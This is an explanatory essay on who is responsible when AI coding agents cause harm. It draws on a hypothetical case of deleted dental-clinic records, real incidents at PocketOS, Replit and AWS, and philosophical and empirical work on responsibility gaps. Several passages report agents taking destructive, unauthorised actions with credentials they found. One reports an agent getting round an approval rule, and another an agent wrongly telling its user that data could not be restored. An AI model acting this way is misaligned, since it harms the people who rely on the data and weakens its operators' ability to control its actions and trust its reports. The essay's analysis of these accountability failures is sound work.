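# Who is responsible when AI agents act faster than their operators can follow

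## What is a responsibility gap, and who stands behind an AI agent?

A responsibility gap occurs when someone ought to answer for a harm but no one meets the usual conditions for being held responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004, when he argued that people cannot fairly be held responsible for learning machines whose behaviour they can neither predict nor control. AI agents have made this a practical problem for ordinary companies. In an AI agent, a model pursues a goal over many steps using tools, accounts and other software. The agent edits the file, sends the payment or deletes the record itself, whereas a chatbot produces text and a person decides what to do with it.

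In a hypothetical case, a company keeps appointment and treatment records for forty dental clinics. A programmer there asks a coding agent to repair a broken test environment, a practice copy of the system where mistakes do no harm. The agent runs into an error, finds an access key in a file and uses it to delete a storage volume so it can start again. The volume holds the clinics' live records and their backups. The deletion takes eleven seconds. The next morning, a patient loses a surgery date she had waited months for because her clinic no longer has her file.

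Each party responds truthfully. The company that trained the model points to its documentation, which warns against giving agents access to live systems. The vendor that built the coding tool points to an approval setting that its customer had switched off. The records company points to the programmer. The programmer replies that she asked only for a repair to the test environment, and that another team issued the key.

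Something similar happened in April 2026 to PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident-monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, a coding agent wiped the firm's live database and all its backups in nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Commentators placed the blame differently. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, blamed the infrastructure provider, Railway, more than the model, because Railway's interface let a single call erase a volume and its backups without confirmation, as TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* recounts. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* traces the loss in part to the decision to let an agent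 into the live system at all, and both explanations can be right.

### The parties and what each controls

The developer trains the model or builds the agent product around it, so the invented case has two developers, the model company and the tool vendor. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to work and gives it tasks, credentials and an environment, here the records company. The operator is the person or team within the deployer that runs the agent and has the job of watching it. The user is the person whose request starts the agent. A third party is anyone, such as the patient, whom the agent affects and who has no contract with those running it. The clinics are not third parties because they pay the records company and can hold it to the terms they signed.

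The agent itself does not belong on this list. Air Canada told a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own words. The tribunal still ordered the airline to pay, according to The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*

Finer divisions exist. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, separates the firms that supply models, tools, building platforms and finished systems, and adds deployers, end users and third parties, which makes seven kinds. (Railway would count as a supplier of tools.) Its annex, a working document that the group behind the paper did not adopt as a final position, lists what each party controls. Fitted to the invented case, it looks roughly like this:

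| Party | In the case | Controls | Does not control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Model company | Training, safety tests, built-in guardrails | What others connect the model to, and how they prompt it |
| Developer of the agent product | Tool vendor | Standing instructions, choice of tools, approval features | How far the customer relies on the product |
| Deployer | Records company | Permission to read, write and delete; rules for human oversight | Design flaws in the product |
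| Operator | The team that issued the key | Daily configuration, monitoring, the power to pause | The model's underlying behaviour |
| User | Programmer | The request, and any approvals that fall to her | Design flaws in the product |
| Third party | Patient | Almost nothing, beyond a complaint or a claim | Every decision above |

The model company can change how the model behaves but has never heard of the clinics, while the programmer knows all about the clinics but cannot change the model. This split is a problem for accountability, which *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) argues has to rest with at least one person who has both decisive control over the outcome and an informed understanding of it. The paper describes the same split at every level: developers cannot see how models reach their conclusions, users cannot fully control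 them, and organisations often struggle to trace a decision afterwards.

These are roles, and one firm or person can hold several. A model company that sells a finished agent to the public is both kinds of developer. A deployer that builds its agents in-house takes on the tool vendor's role and can no longer blame a vendor. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running on its own models broke into another organisation's systems, and OpenAI was both developer and deployer. A private person who runs an agent on her own e-mail is user, operator and deployer at once.

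Developers' descriptions of how responsibility is divided deserve some suspicion. OpenAI's announcement of an agent for ChatGPT assured users "you're always in control", which Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) reads as portraying the user as the responsible actor. For corporate customers, OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) places responsibility for the outcome on the person or organisation that deployed the agent. Neither text places that responsibility on the developer, though the corporate guide does accept narrower duties for a provider that runs the agent platform, such as securing the service and protecting the credentials it stores.

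An agent may also have no one behind it. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running years after its owner has died. If it then does harm, there is no one to hold responsible. This is an extreme case, since agents at work in companies have many people behind them, and the difficulty is deciding which of them is responsible.

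### Five meanings of "responsible"

When the patient asks who is responsible, she could mean several things. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart separated four senses of the word in 1968, and later writers have revised his list. For AI agents, five senses are worth distinguishing.

One way to be responsible for a harm is to have caused it. The programmer did, but only in the sense that someone who flips a switch causes a short circuit when a careless electrician has miswired it. Being to blame also requires a bad intention, or knowledge and control that the person failed to use. Answerability is the duty to explain what happened and why, whether or not one is to blame. The records company owes the patient an explanation even if it took every reasonable precaution. Liability is the legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty. Legislatures and courts sometimes impose it without any fault,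 as they do on makers of defective products. People can also be responsible for preventing the next harm, a duty they have before anything has gone wrong.

Someone can be responsible in one of these senses but not in another. An insurer could pay the patient in full even if no one ever tells her why her file disappeared, and the model company could publish a thorough explanation without owing her anything.

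### Four gaps

If responsibility has several senses, it can fail in several ways. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) criticise earlier writers for treating the gap as a single problem about blame and learning machines. They describe four connected gaps with different causes and argue that systems that do not learn can also produce them.

The culpability gap is the one Matthias had in mind. People are culpable for a wrong when they intended it, or had enough knowledge and control to avoid it. There is a gap when everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's example is an automated car crash to which a driver, a carmaker, two software firms and several public agencies all contributed, but which none of them could have predicted or prevented alone. Students of bureaucracy have long written about part of this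 problem, "the problem of many hands", in which a large organisation does harm through many small contributions. AI adds more contributors, and behaviour that is harder to predict and explain.

There may well be no culpability gap in the records case. A team left a key to live data where an agent could read it, and someone switched off the approval step. If those people knew the danger, or should have known it, they can be blamed for ordinary carelessness. The fact that four parties blame one another does not prove that all four have a good excuse. If they all do, everyone has less reason to take care next time, the victim is less likely to get compensation, and people start looking for a scapegoat, most obviously the programmer, whose name is on the request.

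Moral accountability is the ordinary duty to give other people one's reasons when they ask. The gap appears when the person who used a system cannot make sense of what it did, like a doctor who cannot explain the basis of a computer-aided diagnosis to a patient. The programmer is in that position because she can say what she requested but not why the agent went on to delete a volume. The agent can generate an explanation on demand, but IMDA's paper warns that such text may not match the process that produced the action. Records of the agent's steps are also of limited help. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a guide by six cyber-security agencies from five countries, warns that agents' logs are very large, often repetitive and loosely structured. It adds that when several agents share a task, fragmented logs can make it hard to tell which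 component or design choice caused an error. Besides the technology, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci blame commercial secrecy and workplaces that give engineers little occasion to explain themselves to one another.

The case as described has no public accountability gap, because that gap concerns officials. Public bodies must explain their actions to a forum, such as a parliament or a court, that can question and judge them. If the forty clinics belonged to a public health service, the gap would appear, because the official who had to explain the loss would depend on a private company for the facts. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite private contractors for welfare systems in some US states who could not, or would not, disclose why their software had failed. Programmers whom no citizen could question had taken over discretion that once belonged to case officers.

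The active responsibility gap opens before any harm occurs, and it has two forms. In the first, people do not realise that a duty is theirs. The vendor's engineers, for example, may believe that guarding against deletions is the customer's job. In the second, people know their duty but lack the skill, motivation or authority to carry it out. Someone on the operating team may have known that the key was too powerful and given up after two unanswered requests to replace it. This gap gets less attention than blame, but in the records case it came first, and the deletion would not have happened if one person had treated the key as their own problem.

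### Blast radius and machine speed

Two features of agents make all this worse than it was with earlier software.

Blast radius is everything an agent could damage or disclose with the access it has or can acquire, including access its task doesn't require. The phrase is common among security engineers, and the six agencies use it without defining it. OpenAI's corporate guide splits the idea into three parts. An agent's reachable surface is the data and systems it can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can send things to. Its effective blast radius is the harm that remains possible with security controls in place. Its maximum completed effect is the most serious result it can cause before another independent decision is required.

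The programmer's task needed one test volume, but the key extended the agent's reachable surface to the live records of forty clinics. No control prevented the agent from using the key to delete those records, so the effective blast radius included all of them, and the maximum completed effect was their loss, backups included. The definition covers this key through the words "or can acquire", because nobody gave it to the agent, which could get it from a file. A control can also shrink one part of the blast radius and leave another unchanged. OpenAI's guide describes an agent that reads customer cases and drafts replies. A person who approves each reply can stop a bad one from going out, but the agent has already read the sensitive records and may be able to disclose them by some other permitted route.

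Machine speed is action so fast or so parallel that harm can be complete before a person has understood it. A computer can do a lot in eleven seconds, but a person reading a log can take in very little. A hundred slow agents working in parallel can outpace a supervisor as easily as one fast agent can. Someone can correct a chatbot's wrong answer later, but, as George Mason University (2026) observed in a brief on agentic AI, an agent's wrong action may be irreversible before anyone can intervene. OpenAI told users in its launch text that they could stop a task at any point. Even if the programmer had had a working stop button throughout those eleven seconds, she would have had to notice the command, work out which volume it named and realize that the volume was live before she knew to press it.

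Blame usually depends on knowledge and control. An agent's blast radius bears on what its operator could have known, and its speed bears on what the operator could have stopped. If a reasonable check would have turned up the key, ignorance is a poor excuse. If nobody could have halted the deletion in time, it makes little sense to blame the programmer for failing to, and the question becomes whether to blame whoever let the agent start with no barrier in its way. An operator who knew how far the agent could reach, and knew that no one could step in, took a gamble and can answer for it. The argument for a real culpability gap is strongest when no reasonable check would have revealed the agent's reach and the agent acted too fast for anyone to react.

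### Between organisations, and inside one

The records case contains a gap of each kind. Inside the company, one team issued the key, a manager switched off approvals and a programmer typed the request. Nobody had both the job of knowing what the agent could reach and the authority to stop it. IMDA's paper relays a real example of how weak such arrangements can be. An agent had fixed a bug and needed approval from the head of engineering to put the fix into the live system, but he was off work in another time zone. The agent found a way round the approval rule.

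An outsider can still have someone to turn to when there is a gap like this. The patient can question the records company without knowing which employee made the mistake, and the company's managers can close the gap by deciding who is in charge of what. The gap endangers the staff most, because a company under pressure can settle the matter by blaming one of them.

When several organisations are involved, nobody has the authority to assign the missing job. The vendor may hold the record of the agent's steps, the model company knows how it trained the model, and the records company knows where the key came from. Each can say in good faith that the decisive information is elsewhere. The chain may also be longer than the deployer realises, because agents can start sub-agents and hand on tasks. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that operators do not always see this happen.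 Contracts can divide the loss among the firms that signed them, but the patient signed none, and IMDA points out that outsiders generally cannot enforce protections agreed between other parties.

The two kinds of gap also make each other worse. When the manager switched off the approval step, he removed a safeguard inside his own company and also gave the vendor its defence.

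## Does a gap exist if people built the agent and switched it on?

An agent does nothing until someone trains a model, builds a product around it, gives it credentials and sets it a task. All of these people could have acted differently. Some philosophers therefore deny that agents create a culpability gap, and the dispute depends on what it takes to deserve blame.

On most accounts, a person is to blame for a harm only if she caused it and also meets conditions of control and knowledge. *Mind the Gap* (Goetze, 2022) gives a standard version of both. The control condition requires that she in some sense controlled whether the harm happened. Some philosophers take this to mean that she intended the harm, others that she acted on motives of her own that were responsive to moral reasons. The knowledge condition requires that she knew, or should have known, that the harm could follow from what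 she did.

An important part of the argument about AI agents is an older one about whether careless people are to blame for not knowing what they "should have known". Michael Zimmerman holds that ignorance excuses people unless it came from an earlier act that they knew was wrong. George Sher thinks people can be responsible even if they never noticed they were acting wrongly, as long as their ignorance came from the beliefs, desires and habits that make them who they are. Suppose the team that left the key in a file never gave it a thought. Zimmerman would excuse them, but Sher could still blame them if leaving keys lying around was in character for them.

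### Matthias and Sparrow

The argument Matthias published in 2004 goes roughly like this:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if she can predict its behaviour well enough and control it.
2. With an ordinary machine someone can. The maker fixes the rules by which it works, and the operator takes over responsibility by using it as the manual describes.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules while in use, in response to surroundings the maker did not choose.
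4. So neither maker nor operator can predict or control what it will do.
5. So it is unfair to hold either of them responsible, and the machine cannot be responsible either.

Matthias thought society would have to give up such machines or live with the gap, and he did not expect it to give them up.

The premise about learning fits many of today's agents poorly. A coding agent usually runs on a model whose training ended before the customer bought it, and the model doesn't change while the agent works. Even so, nobody can predict everything an agent will do, because nobody can test more than a tiny fraction of the situations it may meet. In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, Hilbert (2026) puts the number of possible full-length inputs to GPT-4, a model now out of service, at a 1 followed by about 640,000 zeros.

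In 2007 Robert Sparrow reached a similar conclusion about autonomous weapons by considering who could be blamed. His argument applies to Goetze's example, in which armed drones mistake a mountain village for an insurgent compound and shoot a girl who is talking to a friend on a walkie-talkie. The programmers can reply that they warned the army that the drones could misidentify targets. The officer who launched the drones did not pick the target, and the more freely a weapon picks its targets, the less fair it is to blame the officer for the choice. Punishing the drones would achieve nothing, since they cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths.

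That last step belongs to the ethics of war, and there is no matching principle that a company may delete a file only if someone can take the blame for it. But the elimination of candidates applies easily to software, with the developer in place of the programmer and the operator in place of the officer, and it leads to the same excuses as in the records case.

### Why negligence might be enough

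In 2022, Peter Königs put two challenges to people who believe in a responsibility gap. They have to say exactly when it arises, since a chainsaw is dangerous and hard to control but nobody thinks it creates one. They also have to say why anyone should worry about it. He considers the fear of bad consequences and the worry about just war, and rejects both. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, class him among the "deflationists", who think existing institutions can absorb whatever uncertainty is left. Daniel Tigard had denied the gap more flatly in 2021, arguing that holding one another responsible is a flexible practice that can extend to new technology.

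The best argument against a gap is probably a simpler one. Negligence in choosing to deploy is enough for responsibility, even if nobody foresaw the particular act. A company that deploys an agent it cannot predict, with access that allows serious damage, knows it cannot predict the agent and has control over the decision to deploy it. On this view, the unpredictability that Matthias offered as an excuse is part of what makes the company negligent.

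*The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) argues that the designer of a hospital's AI system is responsible for how it performs, the hospital and the doctor share responsibility for using it, and the treating doctor is responsible for acting on its output. When something goes wrong, the question is which of them failed in an obligation. On this view, a gap would open only if the machine had enough agency, or something close to agency, to be morally responsible itself. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, argue that opacity doesn't change this much. They point out that full traceability is rare in aviation and pharmaceuticals too, and that responsibility there still falls on the people who made decisions about design, deployment and governance.

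Their main example is a lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth. Families of dead patients allege that the company used an algorithm to refuse care that doctors had approved, knowing that the algorithm had a 90% error rate. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that human reviewers made every coverage decision. The two sides disagree about who decided what and what they knew at the time, and ordinary ideas of fault are enough to deal with that disagreement.

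### A foreseeable kind of harm that takes an unforeseeable course

The negligence view looks weakest when everyone could foresee the general kind of harm but nobody could foresee how it would happen. Suppose the records company had been more careful. It locked its keys away, left the approval step on, and checked that the agent could reach only the test environment. The agent gets stuck and sends a request to an internal maintenance service. The service grants temporary access meant for cleaning scripts, and the agent uses it to delete what its records label as test data, but the data is live. Everyone at the company knew that agents sometimes delete the wrong thing, but nobody could have foreseen this sequence of events.

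The company may still be at fault, because guarding against a kind of harm doesn't require predicting how it will happen. A backup that no credential on the network could access would have saved the records however the agent got in, and a company that knew deletions happen and kept no such backup was careless. The same reasoning applies to the PocketOS deletion, where one call erased the backups along with the database. Somebody could have kept a copy out of the agent's reach, whatever led it to make that call.

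If the company had also kept an offline backup, but the clinic entered the patient's surgery date in the day since it was made, everyone would have taken reasonable care and she would still have lost her place. Someone who denies the gap will call this an accident, like a fire in the server room, and say that nothing is missing because nobody ought to be blamed for accidents. Someone who believes in the gap will answer that the agent, unlike a fire, read an error message and found a way around it. If a human contractor had done the same, the patient could at least have asked that person why, and perhaps resented them, but the company replaced the contractor with an agent and left her without such a person.

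This looks like a real culpability gap, but a narrow one, because it arises only when people take reasonable care at every stage. How often that happens is an empirical question, and a company that has just lost forty clinics' records has a strong incentive to claim that everyone involved took such care.

The negligence view also has a problem with proportion. Suppose a thousand companies leave the same access key, with the same excessive permissions, in the same sort of file, and one of them loses everything. They were all equally careless. Philosophers discuss this as moral luck, and it also applies to drivers who glance at their phones. Agents make the problem worse because the amount of damage they can do may turn a small lapse into a very large loss. The deployer is to blame for the lapse, but that may be much less blame than the harm seems to warrant.

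### Taking responsibility without being to blame

Goetze accepts that sometimes nobody is blameworthy, but he denies that this frees everyone from further responsibility. He rejects four earlier proposals: legal liability, a new theory of moral responsibility, blaming the machine, and enforceable professional codes. He considers them workarounds that all seem arbitrary.

Goetze's own proposal starts from vicarious responsibility, in which one agent is responsible, in some sense, for the behaviour of another. Computing professionals have a special connection to the systems they develop, which he calls moral entanglement. It obliges them to take responsibility for the harm those systems cause, even when they don't deserve blame for it. Similarly, if a dog that has always been gentle bites a child, the owner may have done nothing wrong, but it would be wrong for her to walk away. She ought to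 apologise, pay the doctor and buy a muzzle. Goetze thinks the duty rests on moral norms that people already accept, however vague, so no authority has to invent it.

The obvious objection is that this reply doesn't address Matthias's question, which was whom it is fair to blame. Saying that nobody can fairly be blamed, but that somebody should take responsibility anyway, accepts his conclusion. The reply also resembles the workarounds that Goetze criticises.

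The objection is right about blame, but how much this matters depends on what people want blame to do. Goetze thinks catharsis and retribution are less important than two other functions of blame, making wrongdoers see the moral reasons they ignored and getting them to do better next time. A developer who explains a failure, compensates the victim and changes the product has improved without being blamed, but this does not provide retribution. In 2016 John Danaher coined the term "retribution gap" for situations in which people want to punish someone but find no fitting target.

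The debate may also have been too narrow. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, observes that discussion of AI has focused on who is the author of an action and liable for it, with some attention to the obligation to justify one's conduct. Goetze's duty is closer to a duty of care, which has received less attention.

Goetze's duty falls on computing professionals, but in the records case the company that gave the agent its credentials was much closer to the harm than the model company's engineers were. The argument should also cover deployers, since they too chose to act through the agent. But then several parties would have a duty to take responsibility, and each would have a reason to wait for the others.

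### Hilbert's five layers

Hilbert, a communication scholar at the University of California, Davis, concedes much less. Every machine-learning system, he argues, begins with an objective that some person chose, and people go on making choices right up to the moment of use and beyond. What comes out is a composite of their intentions. He sorts the choices into five layers, which fit the records case like this:

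| Layer | What people choose | Who chose in the records case |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective | What the system learns to optimise | Model company and its investors |
| 1. Training | Data, architecture, the feedback that shapes behaviour | Model company |
| 2. Deployment | Setting, standing instructions, safeguards or their absence | Tool vendor and records company |
| 3. Use | The request | Programmer |
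| 4. Continuing care | Whether to watch for harm and correct it | Operator and programmer |

At each layer, Hilbert asks whether the intention belongs to that party, whether the party's choice caused a foreseeable harm, and how large its share of responsibility should be. The more specific the intention, the greater the responsibility. Someone who makes a one-sided die knows how it will land, while the maker of a fair six-sided die chose the range of results but not any particular roll. If five identical rolls in a row caused damage, a clear warning might shift responsibility to the person rolling. (Hilbert puts the chance at 0.01%, which is right for one named number. For any number, it is about 0.08%.) A language model is like a die with an astronomical number of sides, and its makers shaped the odds. They can be responsible for an output they didn't specifically intend if their choices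 left that category of output a foreseeable risk.

On this account, the careful company's deletion can also be traced to people, who chose the agent's objective, access and safeguards. Destroying data is a foreseeable category of harm for an agent. The link to people would break only if a system rewrote its own objective so completely that its new goals no longer derived from any human input, and Hilbert says no existing system can do that. When one model generates the training signal for another, there are more steps to trace, but they still lead back to people.

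Matthias could accept most of this, since he never denied that people build learning machines on purpose. An unbroken chain of human choices shows where a harm came from, but it doesn't show that anyone along the chain had the control and knowledge that blame requires. Hilbert allows that unforeseeability weakens responsibility, and he describes his notion of intention as sufficient for liability under tort law (which covers civil wrongs) and agency law (which covers acting through others). He makes a good case that there is nearly always someone to sue, but his argument does less to settle whether there is always someone to blame.

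His grading also leaves open whether the parties' shares add up to full responsibility, because every share could be small if poor foresight reduces each party's responsibility.

### A theorem about shares

Tibebu and Shemtaga claim to prove that this can happen. They model groups of people and AI agents who influence one another, and they set four requirements for any scheme that divides responsibility for an outcome:

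- Attributability: only those whose actions affected the outcome get a share.
- Foreseeability: nobody's share exceeds the probability of the outcome, given what they did and knew.
- Non-vacuity: at least one share is above some minimum.
- Completeness: the shares add up to 1.

An agent's autonomy, for this purpose, is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1. One is the fraction of its actions that fall outside what its supervisor would approve, and the other is how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. The theorem concerns loops in which people and agents react to each other. Let Λ be the lowest autonomy among the agents in such loops, and *n* the number of members in the smallest loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga derive that no member can foresee the loop's joint outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ. No share can be larger than that, so all the shares together come to at most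 *n*(1 − Λ). Completeness requires a total of 1, which becomes impossible once

Λ > 1 − 1/*n*.

In a loop of three, the threshold is two-thirds. If Λ is 0.7, each share can be at most 0.3, so the three shares total at most 0.9 and at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. Audits and explanations do not narrow this gap unless they also reduce the agents' autonomy.

The proof also assumes that each agent acts on a mixture of a human-aligned policy and its own policy, and that the loop settles into a single stable pattern. It further assumes that a party can foresee an outcome at least slightly if and only if that party can affect it, and that nobody outside the loop affects the outcome in question.

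The paper's own examples do not reach the threshold. A hospital system scores 0.175 and a trading desk scores 0.621, against a threshold of 0.667. A legislature where officials review AI drafts has no loop. To get a system past the threshold, Tibebu and Shemtaga raise the traders' autonomy until it reaches 0.70. They also tested 3,000 randomly generated systems, but they acknowledge that this checks only whether the model is internally consistent. They have not estimated these quantities in any working deployment.

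Most working deployments probably don't qualify. A loop has at least two members, so Λ must exceed 0.5, which means that more than half of each agent's actions would have to fall outside what its supervisor would approve. Few companies would keep such an agent running. The theorem also doesn't apply to the eleven-second deletion in the records case, because nobody reacted in time for there to be a loop.

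The assumption that outsiders make no difference to the outcome is even more damaging. The engineers who trained the agent and the manager who switched off approvals are outside the loop, and their choices plainly affected what happened. The theorem therefore doesn't apply here, and it can't tell us whether building an agent and switching it on leaves someone responsible. AI agents in the loop can also get shares of responsibility. Two of the three members of the hospital loop are programs, so a scheme could meet all four requirements and still give part of the responsibility to software that can't apologise or pay.

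The cap on foreseeability also leaves a gap in cases with no AI and no loop. Suppose a man loads one chamber of a six-chamber revolver, spins it, points it at a stranger and pulls the trigger, and the stranger dies. The man could foresee the death with a probability of one in six, so the cap limits his responsibility to a sixth, and nobody is responsible for the other five-sixths. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that responsibility can always be fully divided where there are no loops, but they reach this result by assuming that the contributors' chances of foreseeing the outcome add up to at least 1. By ordinary moral standards, the man is to blame for the gamble and fully responsible for the death. A deployer who knowingly runs a small risk of a very large loss is in a similar position, and the cap would also leave that deployer with only a small share of the responsibility.

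### Whom people actually blame

For *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) recruited just under 700 people in the UK and the US for five online experiments. Participants read about an AI system that hacked accounts at a fictional bank after a conversation with a user named Henry Brown. They then rated from 0 to 100 how much each party caused the loss, how much it deserved blame and how able it was to foresee the loss.

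The first 50 participants read that Brown asked the AI to "generate money quickly" and that it chose hacking by itself. They gave the AI an average of 78 for blame and Brown 45. The next experiment varied who had chosen what, with between 52 and 56 people in each group. (The paper reports 159 recruits for it, but the groups add up to 162.)

| Who chose what | Cause: AI | Cause: user | Blame: AI | Blame: user |
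|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the hacking | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the hacking | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| AI chose both | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

Who chose the hacking made a large difference. Who chose the goal made almost none.

Carro and Lagnado recruited 160 people for each of the remaining experiments. In one, they swapped the roles, so that the AI asked a person for money and the person decided to hack the bank. Participants evidently judged people more harshly, giving the person a blame score of about 94, some 20 points more than the AI had received for the same decision.

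Another experiment added the AI's developer. In one version the developer had found in testing that the system could attack banks and released it anyway, and in the other it had skipped the tests. Participants judged the developer about equally harshly in both. With the developer in the story, ratings of the user fell, while ratings of the AI hardly moved. (The paper's statistical summary for this experiment repeats the text of the next one, which makes the details hard to check.)

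When Carro and Lagnado instead described the AI as two components, a language model that planned and a tool that acted, blame for the user who had asked only for money fell from 50 to 28, even though he had done the same thing.

Carro and Lagnado think their results run counter to the responsibility gap, because participants still held people responsible even when the AI had chosen the means. But Matthias's claim was about whom it is fair to blame, and a survey can't settle that. If anything, the drop from 50 to 28 is a reason to be wary of relying on such judgments, since a company could make its user look more or less culpable by changing how it describes the software. The experiments also include no deployer, so they can't show how people would judge an employer that gave an agent too much access. The participants came from only two countries and judged fictional cases.

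The high scores for the AI fit Danaher's retribution gap rather well, since participants put a good deal of blame on something that cannot answer for what it did. Killoran and Park agree that AI systems cannot be responsible, but they would treat such blame as information about what went wrong. They take "I don't know how it works" to suggest a failure of transparency, and "I couldn't change what it decided" to suggest that a design has taken authority away from people who ought to have it. On their account, people who condemn a system as unethical are reporting a breach of standards they thought everyone shared. The patient whose file is gone might well make all of these complaints about the agent, and each would lead an investigator back to somebody at the records company or one of its suppliers.

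## Why do operators not know what their agent can reach?

Whether the records company was careless depends largely on what it could have found out about the key before the agent used it. It might have learned enough by checking the key's settings. But the route from a test environment to live data often runs through systems that other teams or other firms control, which makes it harder to say who should have checked.

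People also use "access" to mean three different things. The task scope is what the agent needs for its job. The permission scope is what its own credentials allow. The reachable scope is everything it can get to by following connections, including with passwords and keys it finds along the way. In the records case, the task scope was one test volume, the permission scope was the test environment and its files, and the reachable scope also included the live records. An administrator can usually find the permission scope on a settings page, but no settings page shows the reachable scope, because it depends on what other people have connected to the systems the agent can use.

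These scopes come to differ without anyone making an obviously bad decision. An agent often runs under the account of the person who started it, so it inherits permissions that person has collected over years of different jobs. Teams share a credential because getting a new one takes a week, and after a while nobody knows who depends on it. Someone creates a token (a string of characters that works as a key) and labels it "domains", but the label does nothing to limit what the token can access. Services hold keys to other services. For example, a program that texts patients about appointments has to look the appointments up. Backups sit beside the data they copy because that is the default. Another team or a contractor may control the setting that would keep these systems separate, and can change it without knowing that an agent is running.

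### One token as a graph

A graph makes these connections easier to see. Each system is a point, and an arrow runs from one system to another if access to the first gives access to the second. Suppose the records company gives its agent one token, labelled "test environment":

```
token → test volume
token → build server → reminder service
```

The task needs only the test volume, but the token also opens the build server because both belong to the same project. The build server assembles new versions of the company's software, and a file on it contains the password for the service that texts patients.

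For each system *i* that the agent can reach, let *pᵢ* be the probability that it does serious damage there within a year, and *dᵢ* the cost if it does. The expected yearly loss is the sum over everything reachable:

*L* = Σ *pᵢdᵢ*

With invented figures, the company's own list looks like this:

| System | What opens it | Probability | Damage | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test volume | The token | 20% | $1,000 | $200 |
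| Build server | The token | 5% | $20,000 | $1,000 |
| Reminder service | Password on the build server | 1% | $50,000 | $500 |
| Total | | | | $1,700 |

Someone who considered only the task would have estimated the loss at $200, but a correct reading of the token's permissions would have raised the estimate to $1,200.

Suppose there is also an arrow that the company doesn't know about. Two years ago, another team gave the reminder service a key that can both read and delete the live records. In a given year, there is a 10% chance that the agent gets into the reminder service, a 10% chance that it then uses the key, and a 20% chance that it destroys the volume once it is in. The combined chance is 0.2%. Losing the volume and its backups would cost $5 million, so this arrow adds $10,000 to the expected annual loss. The true total is $11,700, nearly seven times the company's estimate.

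The company's figure was too low because its table was missing a row. Even a cautious manager who doubled every probability in the table would have reached only $3,400, less than a third of the real figure. The list also goes out of date easily. One new key between two systems extends the reach of every credential that leads to the first system, even if nobody has changed the agent.

Adding up rows works only if the damages add up, and with backups they don't. Losing either the live data or the backup costs fairly little if the other survives, but losing both could put the company out of business. If one action can destroy both, they belong in the same row. If the company kept another copy that no arrow leads to, and the same accident then cost $100,000 in lost work, the row would shrink from $10,000 to $200.

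The company will never lose its expected $11,700 in any single year, so that figure makes the risk look easier to budget for than it is. In most years the company loses next to nothing, and in one year out of 500 it loses $5 million. The damage also includes the patient's missed surgery, which a company that counts only its own costs will leave out.

### Three ordinary deployments

In July 2025, an agent made by Replit, which sells an online tool for building software, deleted a live database during a 12-day coding experiment by Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent "in development" had deleted data from the production (live) database and that this "should never be possible". Fortune (2025) reports that Replit then introduced an automatic separation between the development and live databases. Until then, Lemkin lacked this separation,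 which only Replit could supply as a standard feature. Masad didn't blame Lemkin. He promised a refund and an inquiry into what had happened, according to NDTV.

Lemkin was also mistaken about what he could undo. The agent told him that the database could not be restored, and he repeated this in public before finding that the restore function worked. The Stack thought the affair was overblown and faulted him for taking the agent's word. That seems a little harsh on someone who had just lost his data, but the criticism has a point. An operator has to check the system itself to see whether an agent is right about what it can reach or what can be recovered.

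An outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) helps test whether operators lack this knowledge only because they depend on other companies, since Amazon built the agent, employed the engineers and ran the cloud. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that AWS engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes without supervision in December 2025. Kiro deleted and recreated a system that customers used, causing a 13-hour outage, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*.

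Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the problem. The Financial Times also reported a second outage. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", but The Decoder reports that Amazon also said the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". Both statements could be true if the second incident affected only an internal system.

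Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro normally asks for authorisation before it acts, but the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", as quoted in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. So someone at Amazon was wrong about the permissions, and the company had no outside supplier to blame for the mistake.

Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any tool, or with a person typing commands. Gizmodo accepts this but points out that it happened with an agent. Both points are consistent with the sum above. A badly configured role gives access to a system, and the likelihood of damage depends partly on which person or program uses the role. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no figures in its reply.

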